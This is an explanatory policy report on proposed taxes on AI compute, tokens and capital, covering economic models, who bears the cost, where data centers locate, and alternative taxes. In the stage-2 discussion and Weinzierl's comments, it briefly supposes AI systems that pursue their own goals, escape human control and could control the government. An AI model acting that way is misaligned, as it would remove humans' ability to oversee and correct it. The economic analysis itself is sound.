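With a capital share of 0.4 and ε of 0.5, the maximum is 0.6/1.3, or about 46 percent of output. With a capital share of 0.8, it is 0.2/1.1, or about 18 percent. These maximums are limits, not recommendations, because reaching them would require tax rates of 77 and 91 percent.

Federal, state and local governments in the US together collect about 25 percent of output in taxes. Under the same assumptions, labor taxes alone could no longer raise that much once capital's share passed about 71 percent. If capital's share rose from 40 to 80 percent, the most that labor taxes could raise would fall from 46 to 18 percent of output. But if output tripled over the same period, that 18 percent would equal 55 percent of the original output. The government could then afford everything it buys today, but it would have trouble keeping people without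 capital from falling far behind.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. A 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. As wages shrink, the wealth portion raises most of the revenue. An heir who has never held a job, for example, pays the tax whenever he spends his fortune. Replacing all current US taxes would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. To protect the poor, Korinek and Lockwood suggest paying everyone the same amount of cash or charging higher rates to people who consume more.

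Evasion and administrative costs limit how high a consumption tax can go. If the government reaches that limit and still wants to reduce inequality, Korinek and Lockwood would accept some tax on the normal return. A small tax does little harm because saving decisions were not distorted before it. A compute tax is therefore a secondary option in stage 1.

A supporter could argue that the United States has already reached such a limit politically, since Congress has never adopted a federal value-added tax. That is a reasonable argument for taxing capital, but a weaker one for singling out compute. Gordon and Patel, of the Tax Policy Center, think strengthening general taxes on capital income would do more for workers or the budget than a special tax on AI.

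### Love letters and advertising campaigns

Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes in stage 1, but only on final consumers. Peter Coy illustrated the distinction in a New York Times article excerpted on TaxProf Blog. Economists such as Lockwood would tax someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign. They would let the advertiser use as much AI as is profitable, then tax its profits.

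A freelancer may use one AI subscription for both work and personal tasks. Under a value-added tax, the freelancer could claim back the tax on the part used for work, but the tax office would mostly have to take the freelancer's word for how large that part was.

It is also unclear why a consumption tax should be higher on AI than on books or haircuts. According to Korinek and Lockwood's summary of tax theory, most consumer goods should be taxed equally in today's economy. They expect exceptions to become more useful as labor becomes less important, partly because digital services are easy to monitor, which favors a higher tax on AI. But another of their reasons favors a lower one. A general consumption tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing dishes by hand untaxed, so there is a case for taxing time-saving goods more lightly, and a chatbot that drafts letters saves time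 too.

### Stage 2: AI systems absorb the resources

In the second stage, AI systems run companies on their own and put most of what they earn into more data centers and power plants. People consume so little of the output that a consumption tax would miss most of it. Korinek and Lockwood model this with a single AI entity that owns all the capital. It spends some of its output on its own goals, and the government can't tax that spending. The government takes a share τ of what is left and gives it to people, and the AI entity reinvests the rest.

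A higher tax gives people more this year but leaves less capital to grow for later years. Suppose that capital K grows to GK in a year, after the AI entity's own spending but before tax. People receive τGK, and next year's capital is (1−τ)GK. Korinek and Lockwood assume that a given percentage increase in consumption is worth the same to people at any level of wealth, and that people value each year at β times the year before. Adding up all future years, the part of people's welfare that depends on the tax rate is:

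ln τ / (1−β) + β ln(1−τ) / (1−β)²

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share each year, and the second is the loss from slower growth, which builds up over time. At the best rate, a slightly higher tax would add as much to the first term as it takes from the second, so 1/τ equals β/((1−β)(1−τ)), which simplifies to τ = 1−β. If people value next year at 96 percent of this year, the best rate is 4 percent. This rate doesn't depend on the growth rate G or on the AI's goals.

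Because the tax applies to the whole stock of capital and not just the year's profit, a low rate can take a large share of the gain. If $100 of capital grows to $120, a 4 percent tax takes $4.80, which is 24 percent of the $20 gain.

The best tax rate also depends on how willing people are to wait. In a variant by Korinek and Lockwood, growth is still 20 percent but people are half as willing to move consumption from one year to another. The best rate is then about 10.6 percent, or nearly two-thirds of the annual gain. People take more now because fast growth will make them much richer later. Their payments are at first more than two and a half times as large as under the 4 percent tax, but after about 14 years the 4 percent tax would pay more.

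A compute tax makes more sense in this economy because chips would be the AI systems' most important productive asset. But Korinek and Lockwood say that a complete tax would have to cover all the resources such systems accumulate, including their power plants as well as their chips.

### What Korinek recommends now

The table shows where Korinek and Lockwood put each tax.

| Tax | What it amounts to | Main stage | How they would apply it |
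|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Tax on consumption | 1 | Exempt business customers |
| Digital services tax | Tax on consumption | 1 | Build it into an existing value-added tax |
| Robot services tax | Tax on consumption | 1 | Charge it when the consumer buys the service |
| Compute tax | Tax on capital | 2 | Exempt AI development and tax autonomous AI systems |
| Robot tax | Tax on capital | 2 | Tax only robots that such systems own |

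Articles about the compute tax often quote Korinek, but his and Lockwood's advice is to "avoid taxing AI capital assets in the short term." Nothing in the 2026 economy resembles their second stage. AI companies build data centers quickly, but people own and run those companies, and consumption still makes up about two-thirds of income.

Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. According to the Brookings version of the paper, Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review the recommendations. The connection is relevant because the advice would spare AI companies a tax on their equipment. But the reasoning comes from results published decades before Anthropic existed, and a token tax on consumers would apply to Anthropic's own chatbot subscriptions.

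### Weinzierl's comments

Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School discussed a draft of the paper at a conference. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he agrees that governments will probably rely more on consumption taxes but considers the change less dramatic than Korinek and Lockwood do. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and the US income tax exempts so much saving that for most households it resembles a tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood accept much of this in the published paper and thank Weinzierl for the point.

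Weinzierl worries more about people having nothing to do. Korinek and Lockwood's model redistributes money by paying everyone the same amount, partly because it includes no other way to help. Weinzierl doubts that a universal basic income would be enough to get a society through such a change. He suggests large wage subsidies, including for meaningful work that is now unpaid.

On capital, Weinzierl departs from the standard theory, which judges a tax by its effect on people's well-being. He thinks taxes also serve to "legitimate the political-economic system". If most people think the owners of AI have won unfairly, taxing those owners may be worth some lost investment, which would matter less in a very rich economy. This is a better argument for taxing capital than anything in the 1971 framework, but it applies at least as well to taxes on profits and capital gains, which people can connect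 to rich owners more easily than they can a charge on chip-hours.

Weinzierl also asks why an AI that had escaped human control would let people tax it. Korinek and Lockwood's partial reply is that their model could also describe an economy in which a few people own the AI systems and already have everything they want, or one in which a government runs them for the public. Taxes could be collected in either economy. But if the AI controls the government, the 4 percent rate has no practical meaning.

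### Albrecht's case for a subsidy

Albrecht goes further than Korinek and Lockwood and suggests that the right tax on compute might be below zero. Economists often recommend taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others, and by the same logic the government should subsidize an activity that benefits others.

Buying compute could benefit people other than the buyer in two ways. Chipmakers get better with practice, so today's buyers help make chips cheaper for later ones. Compute is also a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, which many industries use and improve upon. The companies that produce it may capture only part of its value, as Summers argued about robots in 2017. If each $30,000 chip brought $600 of benefits to other people, the government should pay buyers $600 per chip, a 2 percent subsidy. If each chip also imposed $900 of costs on others, for example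 through noise and strain on the power grid, the government should instead tax it $300.

Nobody has good numbers for either side of that calculation, and Albrecht doesn't press the argument. He notes that Nvidia may keep most of the benefit of its own experience, in which case there is nothing to subsidize. He also distrusts such arguments because people can invoke unmeasured benefits or harms to support almost any policy. He concludes only that the case for a tax isn't obvious.

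In *Compute tax* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who had suggested taxing AI hardware, accepts that the tax would do considerable economic damage but says that Albrecht is describing normal times. The blogger asks what a government should do if its other taxes already raise nearly as much as they can and its debt is still about to spiral out of control. In that situation, the premise that better taxes are available is false, and a wasteful tax may be better than a default. The United States is far from that point, since it collects 25 percent of its output in taxes and many other rich countries collect a much larger share.

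### Albrecht against Trammell and Patel

The debate over the compute tax grew partly out of an earlier one about taxing all kinds of capital. On December 29, 2025, the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation. They accept that machines have historically helped workers. A hammer is worth little without someone to use it, so as hammers multiply, employers compete for workers and wages rise. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once robots can use the hammers.

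Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone held the same mix of investments, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, whereas no country has recorded an income Gini above 0.63.

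They conclude that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for richer owners, would be "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They admit that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because saving would be the main source of growth in such an economy. In a note added in January, they concede that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would avoid this slowdown. They still prefer to tax capital because they want ownership of capital, and the political power that comes with it, to stay widespread.

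In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply published on January 8, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that capital's share of income could rise to 60 or 70 percent, but says that reaching 100 percent requires extreme assumptions. Either people must have no advantage over machines at any task, or investment must stay worthwhile however much capital already exists. The second condition is hard to meet because AI chips quickly become obsolete. If chips lose 30 percent of their value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, each new chip must earn 33 percent of its price a year, no matter how many chips there are.

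Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying the tax until labor becomes worthless. His model assumes that savers insist on the same after-tax return and spend their money if they can't get it. Suppose firms use $100,000 of equipment per worker, and the government charges 1 percent of its value each year. Firms would stop replacing their least useful machines until they had, say, $90,000 per worker. The tax would raise $900 per worker, but wages would fall by about $950 because people produce less with fewer machines. Workers would lose $50 even if the government gave them all the revenue. A global agreement wouldn't solve this problem, because owners who couldn't move capital abroad could still save less.

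Trammell and Patel reject the premise that workers still need their share of the machines. Someone who earns nothing from work has no wage to lose, so almost any tax that pays for a cash benefit helps them. Albrecht disputes that policy should prepare now for an economy without wages, when decades of transition probably remain. His argument is stronger for the years when people still earn most of their income from work, and both sides agree that studies of the past show machines and workers mostly complementing each other. His argument is weaker for the first few years after a tax begins, because the tax can't deter the construction of data centers that already exist.

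A compute tax would be a poor substitute for what Trammell and Patel want, even if they are right about the future. Their tax rate would depend on how rich the owner is. A tax on chips would charge a teachers' pension fund and a billionaire the same amount for the same server, and it would miss whatever the billionaire had invested in robots or land.

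## Who would bear the cost: AI users, innovation and the location of data centers

Albrecht expects workers to end up paying for a broad tax on capital. The cost of a compute tax could also fall on chip makers, data center owners, AI companies or their customers, depending on how each group reacts to a change in price. Economists measure these reactions with elasticities. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers offer more when they receive 1 percent more. In a competitive market, buyers bear this share of a small tax:

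supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose an hour on an AI chip costs $4, the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1. If the government taxes each hour at 40 cents, buyers bear 3/(3+1), or 75 percent, of the tax, so they pay $4.30 and sellers keep $3.90. Buyers pay 7.5 percent more, so they buy 7.5 percent less. Sellers receive 2.5 percent less and, with an elasticity of 3, also cut back by 7.5 percent, so supply still matches demand. The split is the same whether buyers or sellers send the tax to the government.

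### How buyers and sellers of AI respond to prices

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on demand in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many providers, and compared providers selling the same open-weight model on the same day. When one provider raised its price by 1 percent, its token sales fell by about 1.1 percent.

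A tax would raise every provider's price, so customers couldn't avoid it by switching providers. As Demirer and colleagues point out, demand in the whole market is therefore less sensitive to price than their estimate suggests. Demand may become more sensitive over several years, because companies take time to decide how much to use AI. In June 2026, Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argued that users were increasingly concerned about cost and were already moving to cheaper models for work that doesn't need the best ones.

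Chips were scarce in 2026. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, as saying the company was still "supply constrained", and notes that Andy Jassy of Amazon expected too little capacity in 2027 as well. When every chip is busy, a modest tax doesn't lead owners to switch any off, because running them is still profitable. Supply is then almost fixed, so under the formula most of the tax falls on the owners.

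Over several years, companies could respond to a tax that lowered their returns by building fewer data centers. According to Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, a trillion dollars or more of data center spending is on its way, and those plans could be cut back. Suppose the supply elasticity rises from 0.2 this year to 5 in the long run, while the demand elasticity rises from 0.6 to 1.5. Buyers would bear 25 percent of the tax at first and 77 percent later. Nobody has measured these elasticities for AI, but the supply elasticity probably changes more over time than the demand elasticity does.

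The shortage could instead let providers pass the tax on to buyers right away, even though supply is fixed. A provider that is turning customers away at its current price could add the tax to its bills and still sell all its capacity.

### From the chip maker to the consumer

Profits vary widely along the supply chain. Ramzanali names Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as the companies making large profits from AI infrastructure and products that distribute AI, and notes that together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. These companies could bear the cost of a low compute tax without going out of business, but they might not choose to.

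Nvidia would share the cost if lower demand from data centers forced it to cut its prices. But while its chips are sold out, Nvidia can sell buyers in Canada or Finland any chips that American buyers turn down. A US-only tax would therefore put little pressure on Nvidia's prices, though a tax in most large countries at once would put more.

Owners of existing data centers have fewer choices, because they have already spent the money. A hyperscaler could accept a lower return, but a smaller cloud company that borrowed heavily might not survive it. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of bonds vulnerable if token prices are lower than expected. The bonds financed companies that borrowed to build data centers before signing tenants. For a company with thin margins, even a 4 percent tax on receipts could exceed its profit.

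Who pays in the first few years may depend on existing contracts. When Virginia began taxing data centers' electricity, *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026), by the law firm Williams Mullen, advised customers as well as owners to check how the tax would affect their contracts. An AI company with a ten-year lease on a building may already be responsible for new taxes under that lease.

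The leading model companies were losing money, so they had no profits with which to pay a tax, though their investors could cover it for a while. They might also be slow to raise prices. Demirer and colleagues found that the prices of popular closed models, which only the developer and its partners can sell, stayed the same for as long as the models were on sale. A company might therefore wait until its next model launch to pass on the tax. Prices of open-weight models change often, and the number of providers serving mostly such models grew from 27 to 90 during 2025. Competition leaves these providers little profit to cover a tax, so they would probably raise prices sooner.

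Business customers can pass the cost on only if their rivals face it too. If every insurer uses AI to process claims, they can all raise premiums by the amount of the tax, but an insurer that is alone in using it has to absorb the tax or go back to employing clerks. Some of the cost would therefore reach people who have never used a chatbot, through slightly higher prices for insurance, banking or legal services.

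Taxes on digital services show that a large, profitable company may pass on a tax it can afford to pay itself. Several countries tax the revenue that big technology companies earn from local customers. Langenmayr and Muddasani found in *Navigating the Amazon* that in most countries Amazon raised its seller fees by roughly the full amount of the tax, and that sellers passed most of the increase on to shoppers. The estimate is not firm, because a June 2025 version of the paper (Muddasani and Langenmayr 2025) put the average increase at only about half the tax. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because Amazon's sellers have few marketplaces of similar size to move to, while buyers of tokens can choose among many providers.

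A law that forbids companies to pass on the tax might not protect customers. Maryland banned fees and surcharges that passed the cost of its digital advertising tax on to customers. According to Brookings, an appeals court struck down the ban in August 2025 because it restricted what companies could tell customers about how the tax affects prices. Even if the ban had survived, companies could have raised their ordinary prices without mentioning the tax.

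### Productivity, small firms and research

Meghan Ostertag, who wrote ITIF's case against the tax, is most concerned about productivity. The Congressional Budget Office expects output per worker to grow by only 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, whereas growth often exceeded 3 percent in the 1960s. Ostertag expects AI to help close the gap and argues that a tax would slow its adoption. She also estimates that at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation, so she sees little benefit from the tax to make up for slower adoption.

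The growth figures show why productivity matters, but not how much a compute tax would reduce it. In one of the few estimates, Lautz and colleagues, who also oppose new taxes on data centers, calculate that Warner's plan to deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers would shrink the economy by less than 0.05 percent in the long run. That is less than $16 billion a year in an economy of about $32 trillion. Warner's plan is mild, and a 10 percent tax on all compute would cost considerably more.

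Max Gulker, writing for Reason Foundation, objects to treating computing like cigarettes, which governments tax partly to discourage smoking, because AI contributes to medical advances, translation and engineering, and inventions of this kind lead to many others. Gulker is certain that a compute tax would harm productivity and competitiveness, but gives no estimate of the harm and relies mainly on Korinek and Lockwood's comparison with taxing steel. A supporter of the tax could answer that work isn't a vice either, yet the government taxes wages heavily. Gulker's point about timing is harder to answer. Nobody knows what an economy run largely by AI would look like, so a tax designed for one now could easily prove unsuitable.

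Neither article mentions who funds its publisher. ITIF's supporters have included large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft, and Reason Foundation has received money from foundations connected to the Koch family, longtime backers of free-market causes. Some of the price evidence also has industry ties, since three of the four economists who studied OpenRouter work for Amazon or Microsoft.

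Ostertag also warns that higher costs would especially discourage smaller firms, though the article gives no figures. The added cost would be minor for most small firms. An office that pays for ten AI subscriptions at $20 a month each spends $2,400 a year, so a 3 percent tax would cost it $72 a year and a 10 percent tax $240.

A young company that sells AI software is much more exposed. Suppose it has $1 million in sales, spends $600,000 on compute and earns $50,000 in profit. A 10 percent tax on compute would cost it $60,000 and turn the profit into a loss unless it raised its prices. A larger rival that runs models on its own chips might avoid a token tax. The young company could switch to an open-weight model, since these cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores. But open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. If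 most customers pass up a 90 percent saving, they must value something the tests don't measure, and a 10 percent tax probably wouldn't make many of them switch.

For a university laboratory with a fixed grant, a 10 percent tax would mean about 9 percent less computing. Casar's bill would exempt some research, and in a shortage an exempt laboratory could pay less than it did before the tax. Suppose supply is fixed and taxed customers will pay no more than $4 for a chip-hour, including tax. After a 10 percent tax, sellers keep about $3.64, so an exempt laboratory could rent the same chip for that price. But drug companies, which Restrepo worried about, might not qualify for a research exemption.

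### Whether data centers would move abroad

ITIF argues that a US tax would send investment to other countries without slowing AI worldwide. It says AI companies are already considering Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates because of political resistance at home. This is evidence that companies can move, but they are looking abroad mostly because of opposition to building data centers, not because of taxes.

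The most useful test is a financial model by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates what a 100-megawatt AI data center would be worth to its owner over its lifetime in each of ten countries. The US figure is about $10 billion, and the table shows how much various changes would reduce it.

| Change | Loss in value |
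|---|---|
| One-year delay in opening | $543 million |
| 3 percent tax on receipts, with none passed on | about $510 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Virginia's electricity tax, if permanent | about $65 million |
| Loss of bonus depreciation | $61 million |

The researchers did not model the receipts tax or Virginia's tax, so those two rows are rough extensions of their results. They found that 5 percent more revenue raises a data center's value by about 8.5 percent, which suggests that losing 3 percent of revenue would lower it by about 5 percent. Virginia's tax adds about 15 percent to the researchers' assumed electricity price, and they found that a 50 percent increase in that price would cost $221 million.

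Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that speed matters more than taxes or electricity prices. This holds for the taxes they studied, but a receipts tax like Wyden's could cost an operator nearly as much as a year's delay. In their ranking, such a delay drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The critics' warning is therefore reasonable for a 3 percent receipts tax if operators bear all of it, but much weaker for an electricity tax or the loss of bonus depreciation.

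If customers paid three-quarters of the receipts tax, the operator's loss would fall to about $130 million, and it would have much less reason to leave. But operators could pass on that much only if customers couldn't easily switch to untaxed data centers abroad. A tax may raise prices for some users and drive some data centers away, but the more of it operators can pass on, the less likely they are to leave.

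Companies that want to avoid a US tax also need somewhere else to build. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing. All the major AI data centers reported in Europe appeared to have less computing power combined than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. The Gulf countries produced about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. One Wall Street analyst told the Carnegie researchers that "power rules everything right now". While electricity is scarce, companies will probably use almost any American site that has it, with or without a small tax. If it becomes plentiful, taxes will have more influence on where they build.

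A data center takes about 22 months to build in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States, but the UAE is also more dangerous. Iran struck two Amazon data centers there in March 2026. In the model, a long war would move the UAE from first place to sixth. India offers foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save an eligible 100-megawatt data center more than $500 million. That would strongly appeal to a company facing a new American tax, although data centers take longer to build in India.

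US export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips, so American companies couldn't move their best equipment there. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have gone further by tying other countries' access partly to their security relationship with the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest negotiating a more lasting version with allies. Such rules could keep data centers out of hostile countries, but they wouldn't stop a company from building in Canada to avoid a tax.

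Training can move more easily than other AI work because it doesn't need customers nearby. It can run for months anywhere with enough chips and power, so a tax on data center operators would probably affect the location of new training sites first. However, few places can supply the electricity the largest projects need, and copyright law could also make some countries unattractive for training.

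Serving users is more closely tied to place, but distance matters mainly when users need fast answers. A self-driving car or a live translator may need an answer almost instantly, while someone waiting several seconds for a written report won't notice a short extra delay. Privacy and data laws constrain location more, because many countries require companies to process some information locally. These laws do more to keep European data in Europe than to keep American data in America. A data center in Canada could serve many customers in New York, and Wyden's staff haven't decided how to treat such foreign sites. A token tax based on the customer's location would remove the tax advantage of moving data centers abroad.

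Existing investment slows any move, but only for a time. Buildings and grid connections stay where they are, but chips and other computing equipment make up roughly 70 to 80 percent of the cost of a new data center, and companies replace them every few years. Each time, an owner can put the new chips elsewhere. That would mean giving up a working grid connection, which is a major sacrifice when a new one can take years.

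### What state and local taxes show

Taxes influence the choice between states more than the choice between countries, because moving to another state is much easier than moving abroad. Uptime Institute's *US states rethink tax breaks amid rising scrutiny and costs* (2026) calls tax incentives a key factor in where large operators build within the country. A state that acts alone may therefore lose projects to its neighbors, but a federal tax would apply in every state. States may also soon have fewer tax breaks to offer. About two dozen of the 38 states with data center tax breaks were considering cutting them back in 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026).

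Some local tax increases have been large. Henrico County, Virginia, raised its annual tax on data center computers from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 of value in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *Institute Aggressive Taxation on Hyperscaler Data Centers*. The tax on a $30,000 server rose from $120 to $780 a year. Prince William County's new rate, which applies to all businesses, is $3.70.

Virginia's electricity tax hasn't yet provided a good test. *Dominion Pockets Profits During Proposed Sale* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the utility Dominion Energy signed contracts for another 5.3 gigawatts of data center demand in the first half of 2026. That was an 11 percent increase since December, according to *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026). But lawmakers approved the tax only on June 22. Since it ends in 2028 and a grid connection in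 northern Virginia can take up to seven years, many of these data centers may open too late to pay it.

### The costs that towns and electricity customers already bear

Supporters of a tax reply that the public is already paying for AI. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper behind Wyden's plan lists higher energy prices, drained resources and workforce upheaval, and argues that the companies that build and benefit from data centers should contribute. As data centers expanded in Virginia, the utility Dominion's profits rose while it was asking households to pay more. Governor Spanberger said the state's new tax would ensure that the industry "does not drive up costs for Virginia families", as Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) reported.

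The law professor Daniel Solove extends this argument well beyond electricity. In *AI's Tax on Society*, Solove (2026) says that AI companies already impose a kind of tax on everyone else through utility bills, depleted water, unpaid use of personal data and creative work, and the lost livelihoods of people AI replaces. If AI companies had to pay these costs, he argues, the market would show which uses are worth having.

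This is a good reason to charge AI companies for the harm they do, but a compute tax would only roughly match that harm. The tax would be the same on a chip in a desert town with little water as on one cooled by cold northern air, and the same on a model trained on licensed books as on one trained on copied books. The Senate passed a more direct measure for electricity on November 19, 2026. According to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026), the bill would speed up the construction of power plants and transmission lines, and make data centers pay for the energy they use and for upgrades to the wider network. The bill would not help workers who lose their jobs.

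Another reason for a town to like a tax on its data centers is that outsiders may pay much of it. If the operator passes the cost on, customers across the country and abroad help fund local schools. President Trump has encouraged communities to bargain with developers in this way. The day after the Senate vote, he also threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that build data centers abroad. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, notes that only Congress can impose federal taxes, and that companies often need foreign sites for reliability, speed and compliance with local data laws. If Congress passed such a penalty, American companies would find it harder to escape a compute tax at home, but foreign companies could still build abroad and rent computing to Americans.

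Governments could also offer faster approval to data centers that agree to pay the tax. The Carnegie researchers oppose subsidies for such a profitable industry and instead suggest quicker reviews for projects that meet certain conditions, which could include tax commitments. By their figures, opening a year sooner is worth slightly more to an operator than a 3 percent receipts tax would cost. Such a deal could raise money without driving investors away, but towns that don't want a data center would have less time to fight it.

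## Other taxes and public stakes proposed for the same ends

Congress could pursue every aim of a compute tax without measuring computing. Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes, released by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in October 2026, spreads the idea of a compute tax over several entries, including taxes on computer equipment, data center electricity, cloud computing and tokens, but has no entry by that name. It also includes a value-added tax, a windfall profits tax, higher taxes on corporate income and capital gains, and public ownership. Patel and Mathur's Brookings survey, *Taxing artificial intelligence*, appeared the same month.

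Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) sort the options by purpose in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, an August brief from ITEP, a progressive tax research institute. They separate general taxes that spread the gains of growth, taxes on AI that charge for the harm it does, and taxes that give the public a stake in AI companies. They put token and electricity taxes in the second group. They don't endorse one approach, but they say Congress should at least strengthen the ordinary taxes on income and profit.

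### A tax on all consumption

The main advantage of a value-added tax (VAT), like the one in Yang's 2020 plan, is the size of its tax base. A 10 percent tax on the $700 billion that hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 would raise at most $70 billion. A 0.7 percent VAT on half of American consumer spending would raise as much, since that half is about $10 trillion. Congress wouldn't have to define AI, and companies couldn't lower the tax by moving servers abroad.

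Muresianu, of the Tax Foundation, points out that the United States is the only developed country without a VAT, and would use one to reduce the deficit and replace part of the income tax. The main weakness of a VAT is that people who gained nothing from AI would pay it too. At a rate of 0.7 percent, a claims clerk who lost a job and spent $30,000 a year would pay up to $210 a year. The government could return the money in equal payments to everyone, but then it couldn't use it to reduce the deficit.

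A VAT would do little to slow automation, because most employers could reclaim the tax on the AI they buy. Insurers and banks might be an exception. Many countries exempt them from VAT, so they can't reclaim the tax on services they buy, and they pay no VAT on wages. If Congress copied that rule, a 10 percent VAT would make an outside claims-processing service 10 percent more expensive for an insurer and leave the cost of employing a clerk unchanged.

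### Profits, shares and inheritances

Higher taxes on corporate profits would fall on the companies that profit from AI and spare those that lose money. Wamhoff and colleagues worry most about companies that report their profits in low-tax countries. They favor charging US tax on foreign profits that other governments tax too lightly. If an AI company reported $10 billion in profit in a country with a 5 percent rate, topping up the tax to 21 percent would raise $1.6 billion.

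ITEP and the Tax Foundation disagree about the immediate deduction for equipment. Muresianu of the Tax Foundation wants to keep it and extend it to other investments, so that the corporate tax applies only to "supernormal" profits, which economists call rent. Wamhoff and colleagues at ITEP suggest repealing it because it favors machines over workers. Repeal would slow automation very slightly, since the deduction saves a company only about 2 percent of the price of a server.

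Much of the wealth from AI has so far taken the form of higher share prices. Bunn and Muresiano note that these prices don't yet reflect taxable profits, but that investors who sell will owe tax on their gains. Wamhoff and colleagues reply that the richest owners often don't sell. A founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $11 billion owes no tax on the gain while holding them, and if heirs inherit the shares at the higher value, nobody pays income tax on the $10 billion. A sale would have produced almost $2.4 billion in tax at today's top rate of 23.8 percent.

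Senator Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax gains on publicly traded shares every year. Owners of assets that are harder to value could wait to pay the tax until they sold, but would owe extra for the delay. The act would tax AI fortunes sooner, though revenue would swing with the stock market, and the government would need rules for years when prices fell. Wamhoff and colleagues admit that direct taxes on rich investors raise technical and legal problems, and see a stronger corporate tax as the backup.

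Gordon and Patel, who also favor taxing capital more broadly, fear that a narrow AI tax would create a "fiscal illusion", in which Congress behaves as though it had dealt with the national debt. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* explains why capital is hard to tax. Employers report wages automatically and workers can't easily move them, while the rules for profits, dividends and capital gains differ and leave more room for avoidance. A global corporate tax would reduce avoidance if enough countries agreed to it.

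### Vinod Khosla's exchange

Fortune (2026) reported in March that Khosla, the venture capitalist who was OpenAI's first institutional backer, wants to tax capital gains at the same rates as wages and, from 2030, use the revenue to end federal income tax for anyone earning less than $100,000. He told Fortune that the plan would be "tax neutral" and remove 125 million people from the tax rolls.

The plan probably wouldn't be revenue-neutral. People who earn $100,000 or less pay about $390 billion a year in income tax. Leaving aside a surtax on investment income, the top rate is 20 percent on long-term gains and 37 percent on wages. To raise $390 billion from that 17-point difference, the government would need about $2.3 trillion of gains each year, more than Americans realized in the boom year of 2021. Owners would also have to keep selling at the higher rate, even though they could hold their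 shares and leave them to their heirs. The plan would be more believable if it also ended the tax break for inherited gains.

The $100,000 limit also means that a one-dollar raise could cost a single worker roughly $13,000, the income tax now owed on that salary. Phasing out the exemption as income rises would fix this but cost the government more.

Since the plan aims to raise no extra money, it mainly serves to persuade the public to accept AI. "Capitalism is by permission of democracy," Khosla told Fortune, warning that voters will revoke that permission if 80 percent of the population is left behind. He would pay more tax himself, but as an OpenAI investor he also has a lot to gain from public acceptance of AI, and the plan puts no special tax on AI companies.

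### Windfall profits and Mark Kelly's fund

A windfall profits tax applies an extra rate to profits above a level the law treats as normal. If a chip maker earned $60 billion on $100 billion invested, and the law treated a 10 percent return as normal, the extra tax would apply to $50 billion. At 40 percent, it would raise $20 billion. Like any tax on rent, it would in principle leave the company's investments unchanged.

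Tax officials would have to decide which profits came from AI. Most of Nvidia's profits do, but Alphabet earns much of its money from search advertising, which AI now helps to run. A tax on unusually high profits in every industry would avoid this problem but would no longer be an AI tax. Revenue is also hard to predict. Congress created a windfall tax on crude oil in 1980 that forecasters expected to raise $393 billion. It had raised about $80 billion when Congress repealed it in 1988, largely because oil prices had fallen. That tax applied to the price of oil instead of to profits, but revenue from a tax on AI profits would depend just as heavily on a boom continuing.

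In 2025, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed the AI Horizon Fund, with windfalls as one possible source of money. Leading AI companies would pay into the fund, and the government would spend the money on workers, energy infrastructure and responsible use of the technology. In his office's *Kelly Releases AI for America*, Kelly argues that companies must help pay for the changes they cause, which could include 12 million job transitions by 2030.

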